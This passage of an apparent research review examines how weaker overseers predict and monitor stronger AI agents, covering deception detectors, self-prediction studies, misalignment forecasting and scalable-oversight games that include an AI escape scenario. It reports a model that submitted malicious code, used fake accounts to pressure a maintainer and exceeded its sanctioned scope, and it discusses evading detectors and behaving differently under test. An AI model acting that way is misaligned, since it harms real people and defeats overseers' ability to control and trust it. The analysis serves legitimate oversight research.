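2. It compresses each simulated sequence of offers with gzip, a standard file-compression program, and does the same with the real offers. If the real sequence compresses unusually well or badly, that type fails the typicality test. Repeating the same offer, for example, makes a sequence compress too well.
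3. It compares its actual total winnings with the simulated totals. If they are unusually low or high, that type fails the payoff test.
4. It permanently rules out any type that has failed either test.
5. If at least one type is left, it plays as before. If none is left, it stops using its models and switches to a fixed defensive policy.

Two settings, δ for typicality and ω for payoffs, determine what counts as unusual. A type passes the payoff test if

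ω percentile of simulated totals ≤ actual total ≤ (1 − ω) percentile.

The typicality test does the same with δ and the compression ratios. At a setting of 0.1, the receiver accepts anything between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and at 0.3, only what lies between the 30th and 70th. Higher settings are therefore stricter. (One passage in the paper says that a small ω narrows the range, but the algorithm and most of the results show the opposite.)

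The payoff test limits the sender considerably. If the receiver accepts everything, 12 random offers add up to 6 on average. With ω at 0.1, a sender that wants to pass as random for the whole game must pay the receiver about 4.6 to 7.4 in total. Offering 0.1 every time would pay only 1.2.

After an alarm, the receiver refuses all remaining offers, so neither side earns anything more. This strategy, called a grim trigger, is meant to deter a deeper sender, which can simulate the receiver and foresee the refusals. The weaker agent's protection therefore depends partly on the stronger agent being able to predict the receiver's response.

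### What the receiver gains and loses

Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of δ and ω. The table gives the receiver's average payoff per round:

| Sender | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random, depth −1 | 0.5 | About 0.4 at the loosest settings, close to nothing at strict ones |
| Depth 1, threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 at most settings, about 0.2 at best |
| Depth 1, threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Below 0.1, except with both settings at 0.1 |

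The detector worked best against the deep sender with the lower threshold. That sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and pay more, and it eventually triggered the detector. Even so, some settings cut the receiver's payoff by more than half.

A random sender gives away half of the money on average, so a sender that needs to keep more than 0.5 gains nothing by imitating one convincingly. Such a sender either avoided the game or triggered the alarm early, and both sides ended up with little.

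Alon and colleagues emphasise that the detector makes outcomes more equal. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, it cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent. But against the sender with the higher threshold, the detector mostly hurt the receiver as well as the sender.

### A game where one side's loss is the other's gain

In the other game, the computer picks one of two payoff matrices at random and uses it for 12 rounds. The numbers are the row player's winnings, which the column player loses:

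| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matrix 1, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Matrix 1, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Matrix 2, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Matrix 2, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which matrix applies, but the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. Neither sees any payoffs until the end.

An informed row player of depth −1 assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it plays Top in matrix 1 and Bottom in matrix 2. A depth-0 column player recognises this and chooses the column that pays zero. A depth-1 row player therefore begins with the move that fits the wrong matrix. In matrix 1, it plays Bottom, so the column player infers matrix 2, chooses Left and loses 4. (The paper names Middle as the worst column in matrix 1 and Left in matrix 2, which contradicts its own numbers.)

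A depth-2 column player expects this trick and chooses Right, which makes the row player lose 2. The depth-1 row player can't represent an opponent that expects the trick, so it treats these choices as random errors.

| Row player | Column player | Result without the detector | Result with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth −1 | Depth 0 | About 0 each | Not reported |
| Depth 1 | Depth 0 | Row player ahead by 7 on average | Not reported |
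| Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Row player loses 2 a round | 0 each |

The detector's clearest success is in the last row of the table. The depth-1 row player can't use the payoff test because it doesn't see its winnings, but it notices that its opponent chooses Right far more often than a depth-0 player would. It then switches to maximin, the action with the best worst case. In matrix 1 that is Top, which guarantees at least 0, while Bottom can lose 2. The depth-2 player's best reply is Middle, and both get 0.

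This works so well because the row player has a safe move that loses nothing, which the column player lacks. If the column player always chooses Right, it can lose 2 a round under either matrix, and no other policy that ignores the row player's moves can guarantee a smaller loss. For an overseer too, the value of detecting a failed model depends on how good her options are without that model.

### The price of false alarms

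Against a random sender, the receiver's model is correct, so every alarm is false. The chance of a false alarm during the game was just under one half with both settings at 0.1, and close to 1 at high settings.

This follows largely from how the detector works. At a setting of 0.1, about a fifth of genuine histories fall outside the accepted range in each round, and at 0.3, about three fifths do. A type that fails once can never return, so the risk accumulates over 12 rounds.

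We can use the payoffs to estimate when the detector is worth using. Suppose that every sender is either random or a depth-1 sender with a threshold of 0.1. The detector lowers the receiver's payoff by about 0.1 a round against random senders and raises it by at most 0.1 against depth-1 senders. It is therefore worth using only if at least half of the senders are depth-1. At these settings, an overseer whose agents are mostly harmless would do better without it.

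More lenient settings might work much better. If the payoff test rejected only the lowest 1 percent of totals, it would raise far fewer false alarms, and a sender posing as random would still have to pay about 3.5 over 12 rounds, almost three times what it would pay by always offering 0.1. Alon and colleagues don't report settings this lenient, so their results may understate how well the basic idea can work. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a measure of how well the model fits.

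An alarm can also have several causes, so an overseer who hears one can conclude that her model is probably wrong, but not that the agent is cleverer than she is. Alon and colleagues assume that the receiver's models are wrong only because their depth is limited. A mistake about the other side's payoffs could also set off the detector, as could an opponent that is shallower than the receiver expects or unusually generous.

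### What a deeper agent can still do

Alon and colleagues assume that the deeper agent knows exactly how the detector works, and they acknowledge that it can predict when the alarm will go off. The agent can then stay just inside the detector's limits, much as an AI model that recognises a test can behave differently during it. They also acknowledge that the detector would miss a perfect imitation.

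But to pass the payoff test by imitation, the deeper agent has to give the weaker one roughly what she expected, which limits the harm even if she never discovers the deception. This protection covers only what the test measures, though, and a running total reveals a loss only after it has happened. An alarm at the end won't deter an agent that behaves normally for 11 rounds and does serious damage in the twelfth. Alon and colleagues say that future versions should handle last-minute betrayal.

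Unpredictable behaviour also makes detection harder, because an agent that often acts erratically gives the weaker one a wide range of things to expect.

In every deceptive pairing, the deeper agent was only one step deeper than its victim, so the simulations don't show whether detection gets harder as the gap widens. Alon and colleagues expect the detector to also work against deeper agents, but they leave that for later work.

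### Do people do anything like this?

The idea behind the defensive policy came from research on people. In the repeated trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the money grows on the way, and the trustee decides how much to return. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) added irritation to a model of how people play this game.

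*Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust* (2023) sets out the rule. When a partner pays less than the player's model predicts, the player shifts partly towards an irritated policy that involves no planning, no concern for fairness and no model of the partner. If her irritability is 0.25, one disappointing payment gives the irritated policy a weight of 25 percent, and another raises it to 50 percent. A payment above expectations then lowers it to 25 percent again.

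Irritation is therefore gradual and reversible, unlike the grim trigger, which is total and permanent. For an overseer worried about false alarms, the gradual version looks better, because one unlucky surprise has little effect and good behaviour restores trust. But it might also let a deeper agent exploit her repeatedly, winning back her trust each time. Alon and colleagues didn't compare the two mechanisms.

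A player could also respond to a surprise by reasoning more deeply. But this can become an arms race that takes a lot of mental effort, and the player risks overestimating how deeply the other is reasoning. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* gives the example of a friend who doesn't wave back. The simplest explanation is that he didn't see you. A deeper one is that he ignored you on purpose, and a deeper one still is that he followed you to that street to ignore you.

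All the detector's results come from simulations of two small games in which the researchers chose the possible types of opponent. Alon and colleagues suggest checking a language model's output against what one would expect in the context, but they haven't tried it. In AIhub's March interview, *AI and Theory of Mind* (2026), Alon described no tests with people or language models. He plans to study how people learn when to think about what others are thinking and when to stop.

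## How well are AI models predicted by other models and by people?

The agents in Alon and colleagues' simulations were small programs with fixed rules. Large language models are far more complicated, but predictions about them are easy to check. A researcher can ask one model what another will do, then run the second model and compare. Researchers call this cross-prediction, or self-prediction when a model predicts its own behaviour. An overseer should ask the agent itself what it will do if models are the best predictors of their own behaviour, but should ask the strongest model she has if general ability matters more. In the second case, a weaker model may be little use.

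### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that later studies build on. The models it tested are now old, but the method is still useful. A typical question asks a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Asking for a feature of the response prevents the model from simply completing the phrase. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

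The comparison has four steps:

1. Record how the target model responds to a large number of prompts.
2. Train the target on 30,000 questions about its own responses.
3. Train a second model on the same number and mix of questions about the target's responses.
4. Ask both models about the target's responses to new kinds of prompts.

Both models learn from the same kind of record, so if the target still predicts itself better, it probably has some access to its own workings that the other model lacks.

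| Target | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain the gap. More training didn't close it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. The models were also better at estimating probabilities for their own behaviour. In one test, training on their own behaviour cut the average error from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3.

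Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on responses from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new questions about itself. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

However, this self-knowledge was limited. The models were wrong about themselves more than half of the time. When asked about a detail of a long response, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than if they had always given the most common answer. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent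 accuracy. Guessing would score 50 percent.

### Why later studies find no consistent advantage

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked many questions such as whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's answer. In one example, they added a misleading fact to a school maths problem whose correct answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in 9 of 10 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10. When Zeng and colleagues asked each model separately whether the edit would change its answer, both said no.

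Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that its code would use certain built-in functions at 92 percent, but it used them in one of five attempts. Across the benchmark, more capable models were not always better at predicting themselves. When predicting whether an edit would change the answer, some small and mid-sized models beat a simple rule by a wider margin than several of the strongest models did.

Zeng and colleagues also trained small models to answer such questions and tested how well they predicted each other. In one pair, the stronger model, Qwen3-8B, sometimes predicted Llama 3.1 8B better than Llama predicted itself. In another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the models had an advantage in predicting themselves on one task. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depended at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whether it was predicting itself.

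Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, instead studied predictions of whether a model would answer an exam question correctly. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict this about themselves and each other. When the predictors could see the model's answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the right answers itself. It scored 83.5 percent on the exam, compared with 78.3 percent for Llama.

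When the predictors saw only the questions, Llama and Qwen were about equally accurate, at 77.6 and 78.2 percent. Always predicting that Llama would answer correctly would do about as well, because Llama gets about 78 percent of the questions right.

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they cover different behaviour. The second character of a response depends on the quirks of one model, which are hard to predict from general knowledge. Whether a model passes an exam question depends a lot on the question's difficulty, which any capable model can try to judge. Whether a misleading fact sways a model depends partly on how convincing the fact is. So a model may have an advantage in predicting its own quirks but little or none in predicting mistakes that many models share. That would explain the differing conclusions, though none of these studies tested it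 directly.

### When the weaker model makes the prediction

Most of these comparisons were designed to test models' self-knowledge. Only some of the results help answer whether a weaker overseer can predict a stronger agent.

| Weaker predictor | Stronger target | What it predicts | Accuracy | Always predicting the most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Features of responses | 36.6% | Just under 33% |
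| Qwen3-8B, trained on the target's record | Gemma 3 27B | Correct or incorrect answers | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' records | Gemma 3 27B | Correct or incorrect answers | 83.6% | 78.8% |

(The figure of just under 33 percent is an estimate. GPT-4o scored 32.6 percent on itself before training, and Binder and colleagues describe this as slightly above the simple rule.)

In Binder and colleagues' study, Llama and GPT-4o both predicted each other poorly, but Llama, the weaker model, was more accurate (36.6 percent, against 31.8 percent for GPT-4o). GPT-4o's responses may simply have been easier to guess, so this doesn't mean that weaker models are better predictors. It does show that being weaker didn't put Llama at an obvious disadvantage.

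Xiao and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their small predictor gained little over the simple rule when it learned only from Gemma's record, but almost 5 points when it learned from the records of eight models, including Gemma. It also predicted Llama 3 70B's correct answers 2.4 points more accurately than Llama's own confidence did.

The small predictor also did well on Qwen3-32B, a larger model whose record it had never seen. Answers given 90 percent confidence should be right 90 percent of the time. By this measure, Qwen3-32B's own confidence was off by 7.3 percentage points on average, while the small predictor's estimates were off by 2.9.

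Predicting whether an agent will fail is easier than identifying its mistakes. Llama predicted Qwen's correctness about as well as Qwen did when the answers were hidden, but the stronger model had the advantage when they were visible because it could compare them with its own knowledge. A weaker overseer may therefore be reasonably good at predicting which tasks will be hard for an agent but poor at checking its work.

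None of these three studies shows how accuracy falls as the predictor gets weaker. To measure that, researchers would need to train several predictors of different strengths in the same way and test them all on one stronger target. In Zeng and colleagues' clearest example, a stronger model, Qwen, predicts a weaker one, Llama. The study closest to the missing experiment tests whether explanations help.

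### Do a model's explanations help others predict it?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers. A model might decide, for example, whether a patient with a certain age, blood pressure and type of chest pain has heart disease. A predictor then saw a similar case, usually with one or two details changed, and guessed what the model would say. It guessed once with only the model's original answer and once with the explanation as well. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and moral dilemmas.

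Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removed:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised average accuracy from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, which removed about 35 percent of the errors. Across the 18 models, the explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of the errors.

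There were five predictors, and the weaker ones gained more:

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

(We calculated the last column from the accuracies. Guessing at random would score 50 percent.)

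Explanations partly made up for a predictor's weakness. They reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst predictors from 14 points to 7, and Qwen3-32B with an explanation did almost as well as GPT-5 mini without one. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash made about a sixth as many predictions as the others, so the predictors weren't all tested on the same cases, but the pattern is strong.

Much of the improvement came from correcting the predictors' tendency to overestimate how often models would change their answers. When a model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39 percent of the time without an explanation and 20 percent of the time with one.

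The averages over all targets don't show how well weak models predict strong ones. However, the three open models in the table are much less capable than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and explanations helped all three predict both. The most capable targets weren't the hardest to predict. Without explanations, the predictors averaged 74.0 percent on Opus 4.5 but only 63.8 percent on Gemma 3 1B and 65.7 percent on Qwen3-0.6B, two very small models. A large capability gap can make an agent hard to predict whether the agent is stronger or weaker than its predictor. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, gave the same answer to nearly every question in a dataset, which no sensible predictor would expect.

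It is less clear that the explanations reveal how a model makes its decisions. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example). For the strongest models in each family, these replacements provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit of the model's own explanations. A model's own explanation was consistently better, which suggests some self-knowledge, but most of the benefit came from having any good reason for the answer.

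Explanations can also be misleading. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. All five predictors guessed wrong after reading between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model. Some of those guesses might have been wrong without the explanations too, but an overseer can't catch such cases by asking more predictors. The models had no obvious reason to hide anything in this test, and Mayne and colleagues don't know whether explanations would help if they had one.

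Asking a model beforehand what its decision will depend on works much worse than asking it to explain a decision it has already made. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) had models forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each, using the same set of scouting reports. It also asked each model which factual questions its forecasts would disagree about. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one model named free throws, but its forecasts actually disagreed about matters such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

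The predicted disagreements matched the real ones less often than if someone had pooled the two lists and divided them again at random. This shows that the lists were systematically different. It doesn't show that the model did worse than blind guessing, because two random halves of one pool naturally have a lot in common. Reading a single forecast helped but still missed many of the disagreements. Reber and colleagues conclude that for important decisions there is no substitute for running the model many times and comparing the results.

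### Forecasting misbehaviour before training

Nobody can run a model that hasn't been trained yet. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as flattering business advice, can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether anyone can predict this before training. Each question names a model, a set of training data and a type of misbehaviour, and asks for the probability that the training will make that misbehaviour more common.

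To find the right answers, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions about each type of misbehaviour before and after training. Every question had one misaligned option, and the model answered it 20 times. They counted a type of misbehaviour as having emerged if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often after training and the increase was larger than harmless training data would produce.

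The final test had 426 cases. It used the five most capable of the 17 models and training data that the forecasting system had not seen. Misbehaviour emerged in 22 percent of the cases. The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen case where misbehaviour emerged than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

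| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model itself | 0.448 |
| Leading language models, simply asked | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model trained on earlier cases | 0.682 |
| How often this type of misbehaviour usually emerges | 0.713 |
| Leading models that also saw results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| Chen and colleagues' system | 0.801 |

When simply asked for a prediction, the leading models all did worse than a rule that ignores the target model and its training data and uses only the base rate, which is how common that type of misbehaviour is. Chen and colleagues built their system around this base rate. Language models read the training data and score how strongly it encourages the behaviour in question and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these scores with the base rate and how often the target already misbehaves.

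A developer can't use the base rate to decide which data to avoid, so its score overstates its usefulness. When Chen and colleagues compared cases involving the same type of misbehaviour, the base rate scored exactly 0.5, while the full system scored 0.79. But the full system captures very little about individual models, and most of its success comes from identifying which datasets are dangerous for models in general.

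Forecasters did much better when they saw the results of training less capable models on the same data. The forecasting scores of three leading models rose from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model's results. Some misbehaviour therefore carries over from weaker models to stronger ones, and an overseer can learn about it with little effort. Even so, the forecasts were only slightly better than the base rate.

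The experiment did not test the case that matters most for a weaker overseer, which is predicting a stronger model. The five targets were stronger than the models that supplied the earlier results but weaker than the leading models that made the forecasts. Chen and colleagues point out that the targets' relative weakness may also explain why they were so bad at forecasting themselves. They may have been poor forecasters in general, rather than unusually poor at predicting themselves.

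The forecasts are also about answers to multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the system to remove suspicious training examples, models trained on the rest usually chose fewer misaligned options. But in long conversations, the improvement nearly vanished. GPT-4.1 averaged 2.91 on a ten-point scale of concerning behaviour after training on the filtered data and 2.95 after training on the full data, a difference that could easily be chance.

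There is much less evidence about how well human experts forecast such behaviour. Before Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues published their 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This suggests that experts would have forecast them badly, but a rating of surprise isn't a probability, so it can't be scored the way Chen and colleagues scored their forecasters. People's expectations of chatbots in guessing games were also very inaccurate. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which language models matched or beat people at forecasting, including forecasts of AI research results.

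### Calling an action harmful and doing it anyway

Asking an agent what it thinks of an action can give a badly wrong prediction of its behaviour, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

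This was the most serious case, but not the only one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general releases, so these runs don't show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

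Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation, ran the model again, and asked it directly about the actions. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

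The investigators asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would cause harm, not whether the model would carry it out, so this wasn't strictly a failure of self-prediction. But an overseer could easily expect a model to avoid an action that it says would harm people, and here that expectation was often wrong. Like GPT-5.2 in the driving dilemma, Mythos 5 acted in a way that its own statement should have ruled out.

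The model's reasoning during the task offers a partial explanation. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make models harder to monitor. A person who read the reasoning might think the model had made an honest mistake about its surroundings, even though the model reached the opposite conclusion when asked directly.

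### When the model thinks about its tester

Tests are a good guide to a model's behavior only if the model behaves the same way outside them. The Institute's December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* gives a reason to doubt this. In 96 percent of the report's test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose, for example, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of evaluations, evaluators will see it misbehave in only 2 percent of them. If it suspects a test in 10 percent of cases after release, it will misbehave 45 percent of the time. A forecast based on the evaluations would be too low by a factor of more than 20, even if the evaluators recorded every result correctly.

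In this example, the model resembles a player one level above the overseer. Suppose the overseer assumes that the model responds only to the task, without thinking about who set it. Her best response is to test the model and release it if it behaves well. A model that works out her plan and behaves well in order to be released is best responding to her. It has reasoned one step further than she has, and she hasn't accounted for that step. She could take another step by disguising her tests, and the model could respond by looking for disguised ones.

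The comparison is limited because a level-k player acts on what she believes about her opponent, while a model can mention that it may be in a test and then behave as it would have otherwise. The 96 percent figure is how often the model considered that possibility, not how often doing so changed its behavior.

Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated and then attacked them, whereas a strategic player who wanted to pass a test would have behaved well. Suspecting a test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in real use, and an overseer who knows only that the model suspects a test can't tell which way to correct her forecast.

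Newer Claude models attacked less often in the Institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but may not if the models behaved better because they recognised the test.

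Unlike a player in a guessing game, an overseer can also read some of the model's reasoning, rerun the model in a simulation and ask it what it is doing, as the Institute's investigators did. These methods don't show for certain what the model would do outside the test. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count a model's harmful action as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model acted that way because it thought the situation was simulated.

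## How fast does oversight fail as the capability gap widens?

Overseeing an agent differs from predicting it, because an overseer can often check a result she could not have foreseen. Someone who can't factor 8,633 can still multiply 89 by 97 to confirm the answer. A beginner who would never have found a grandmaster's queen sacrifice can see that it ended in checkmate. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability, the quality that makes an AI system possible to oversee, as the degree to which people can tell what the system is doing by examining its actions, outputs and other evidence. They can examine this evidence without having predicted what the system would do.

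Checking is sometimes hard, though. One multiplication confirms a pair of factors, but confirming that a program has no hidden flaw means ruling out a wrong result for every possible input. And when Qwen and Llama judged whether exam answers were correct, seeing the answers gave the stronger model an advantage it didn't have when it saw only the questions. So a weaker overseer may also fall behind at checking as the capability gap widens.

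### Oversight as a game with a rating

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between two AI models. The Guard, usually the weaker model, is the overseer, and the Houdini tries to get past it. Every game has a winner.

The researchers had the models play in both roles and used the win rates to give each model two Elo scores per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, then

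Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal scores, the exponent is 0 and the chance is one half. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 1/(1 + 10), or 1 in 11.

These scores measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues measure general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. A model 400 points ahead on Chatbot Arena could be 400 points ahead at a particular oversight game, 50 points ahead, or not ahead at all.

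### Why the slopes matter

Engels and colleagues relate a model's score at the game to its general capability score with a line that is flat at both ends. Below some level of general capability, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises linearly with general capability until the model plays as well as possible, after which more capability doesn't help.

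The first test used a simple counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game. The programs' scores showed all three phases, and the upper plateau began once models found the winning method. This plateau resembles the games in which a level-k predictor only has to reach the last round of elimination, because an opponent's extra depth makes no difference after that.

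Between the plateaus, the effect of a capability gap depends on the slope, which is the number of game points a model gains for each point of general capability. Suppose a Guard wins half of its games against a Houdini of equal general capability, and the Houdini then improves by 400 general points while the Guard stays the same. The formula gives this:

| Houdini's slope | Houdini's gain in game points | Guard's new chance of winning |
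|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 24% |
| 1 | 400 | 9% |
| 2 | 800 | 1% |

The table omits the Guard's own slope because the Guard stays the same throughout. That slope matters when the overseer improves, or when a developer is choosing between a stronger and a weaker overseer. The best game for an overseer is therefore one in which capability helps Guards a lot and Houdinis very little.

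### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues tested 14 language models between February and April 2025. Their Arena ratings ran from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to 1377 for the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. The models played four games:

- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which sixth player is secretly against them, and vote each day on whom to remove. The villagers are the Guards.
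- In Debate, two debaters argue opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source material picks a winner. The judge is the Guard and wins by picking the correct answer.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini adds a hidden flaw to a working program. The program must still pass its normal tests but give a wrong result on one input that the Houdini names. The Guard reviews the code five times and goes with the majority verdict.
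- In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped.

| Game | As Guards become more capable | As Houdinis become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Skill rises, more steeply than for Houdinis | Skill rises |
| Debate | Skill rises | Skill stays flat |
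| Backdoor Code | Skill rises only slightly | Skill rises steeply |
| Wargames | Skill rises | Skill stays mostly flat |

Backdoor Code has the most worrying slopes, but the Guards started with such a large advantage that even the strongest Houdinis won barely half of their games against the weakest Guards. The steep slope also has a fairly innocent explanation, which is that the Houdinis got better at programming rather than at deception. More capable models more often produced a flaw that worked, but Guards were no more likely to miss a working flaw when a stronger model had written it.

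### Overseeing in steps

If a model can't oversee a much stronger one, a developer could try a chain of models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

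Dividing the capability gap into more steps makes each step easier but adds more points where oversight can fail. Which effect is larger depends on whether the game favours the overseer. The table applies the paper's formula, with both slopes set to 1 and the gap divided equally between the steps. An "even" game is one that a Guard wins half the time against a Houdini of equal general capability.

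| Number of steps | Even game, 400-point gap | Guard favoured by 400 points, 400-point gap | Guard favoured by 800 points, 800-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 87.3% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 47.9% | 88.3% |

In the even game, a chain is worse than a single step. The overseer has less than an even chance at each step, so its chance of winning them all shrinks quickly as steps are added. In games that favour the Guard, Engels and colleagues find cases where a chain raises the overseer's chance from about 5 percent to about 95 percent. Nesting therefore helps only when the game already favours the overseer.

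For their four games, they took the fitted lines, chose the best number of steps for each, and calculated the chance of overseeing a system 400 general points stronger than the first overseer:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Three of the four are close to 1 in 11, the rate a single step would give in an even game with a slope of 1.

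### Is Debate really better?

Debate's score of 51.7 percent is about four times that of the next best game, mostly because of how the game is scored. A judge who flips a coin is right half the time, so 51.7 percent is only 1.7 points better than chance. In the other three games, according to Engels and colleagues, random players almost never win.

The slopes are a better reason for optimism. In each result, a single model argues for both the true and the false answer before one judge, so extra persuasive skill largely cancels out. If the debaters' line is flat, a wider capability gap does not make the judge perform worse. The low success rate then mostly reflects a poor judge at the start of the chain, and a developer could raise it by starting with a better judge.

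However, the evidence for those slopes is weak. Each of the four question sets had only 20 items, and in one set the judges hardly improved with capability either. The setup also requires the two debaters to genuinely oppose each other, and the researchers don't assume that more advanced systems would.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* describes the Houdini line in Wargames as mostly constant, but its authors' summary describes it as rising slowly. The flatter the line is, the less the 9.4 percent figure depends on the capability gap, and the more it shows that the first Guard in the chain would lose to almost any opponent.

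### How far can the curves be stretched?

The widest gap between any two models in the study was 274 points. At that distance, people would still prefer the weaker model's answer about 17 percent of the time. The 400-point figures therefore describe a gap wider than any the researchers tested. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* also reports that the chance of success falls to nearly zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, which is more than three times as far as the data reach. (That can't apply to Debate, where the paper has the curve settling near 50 percent.)

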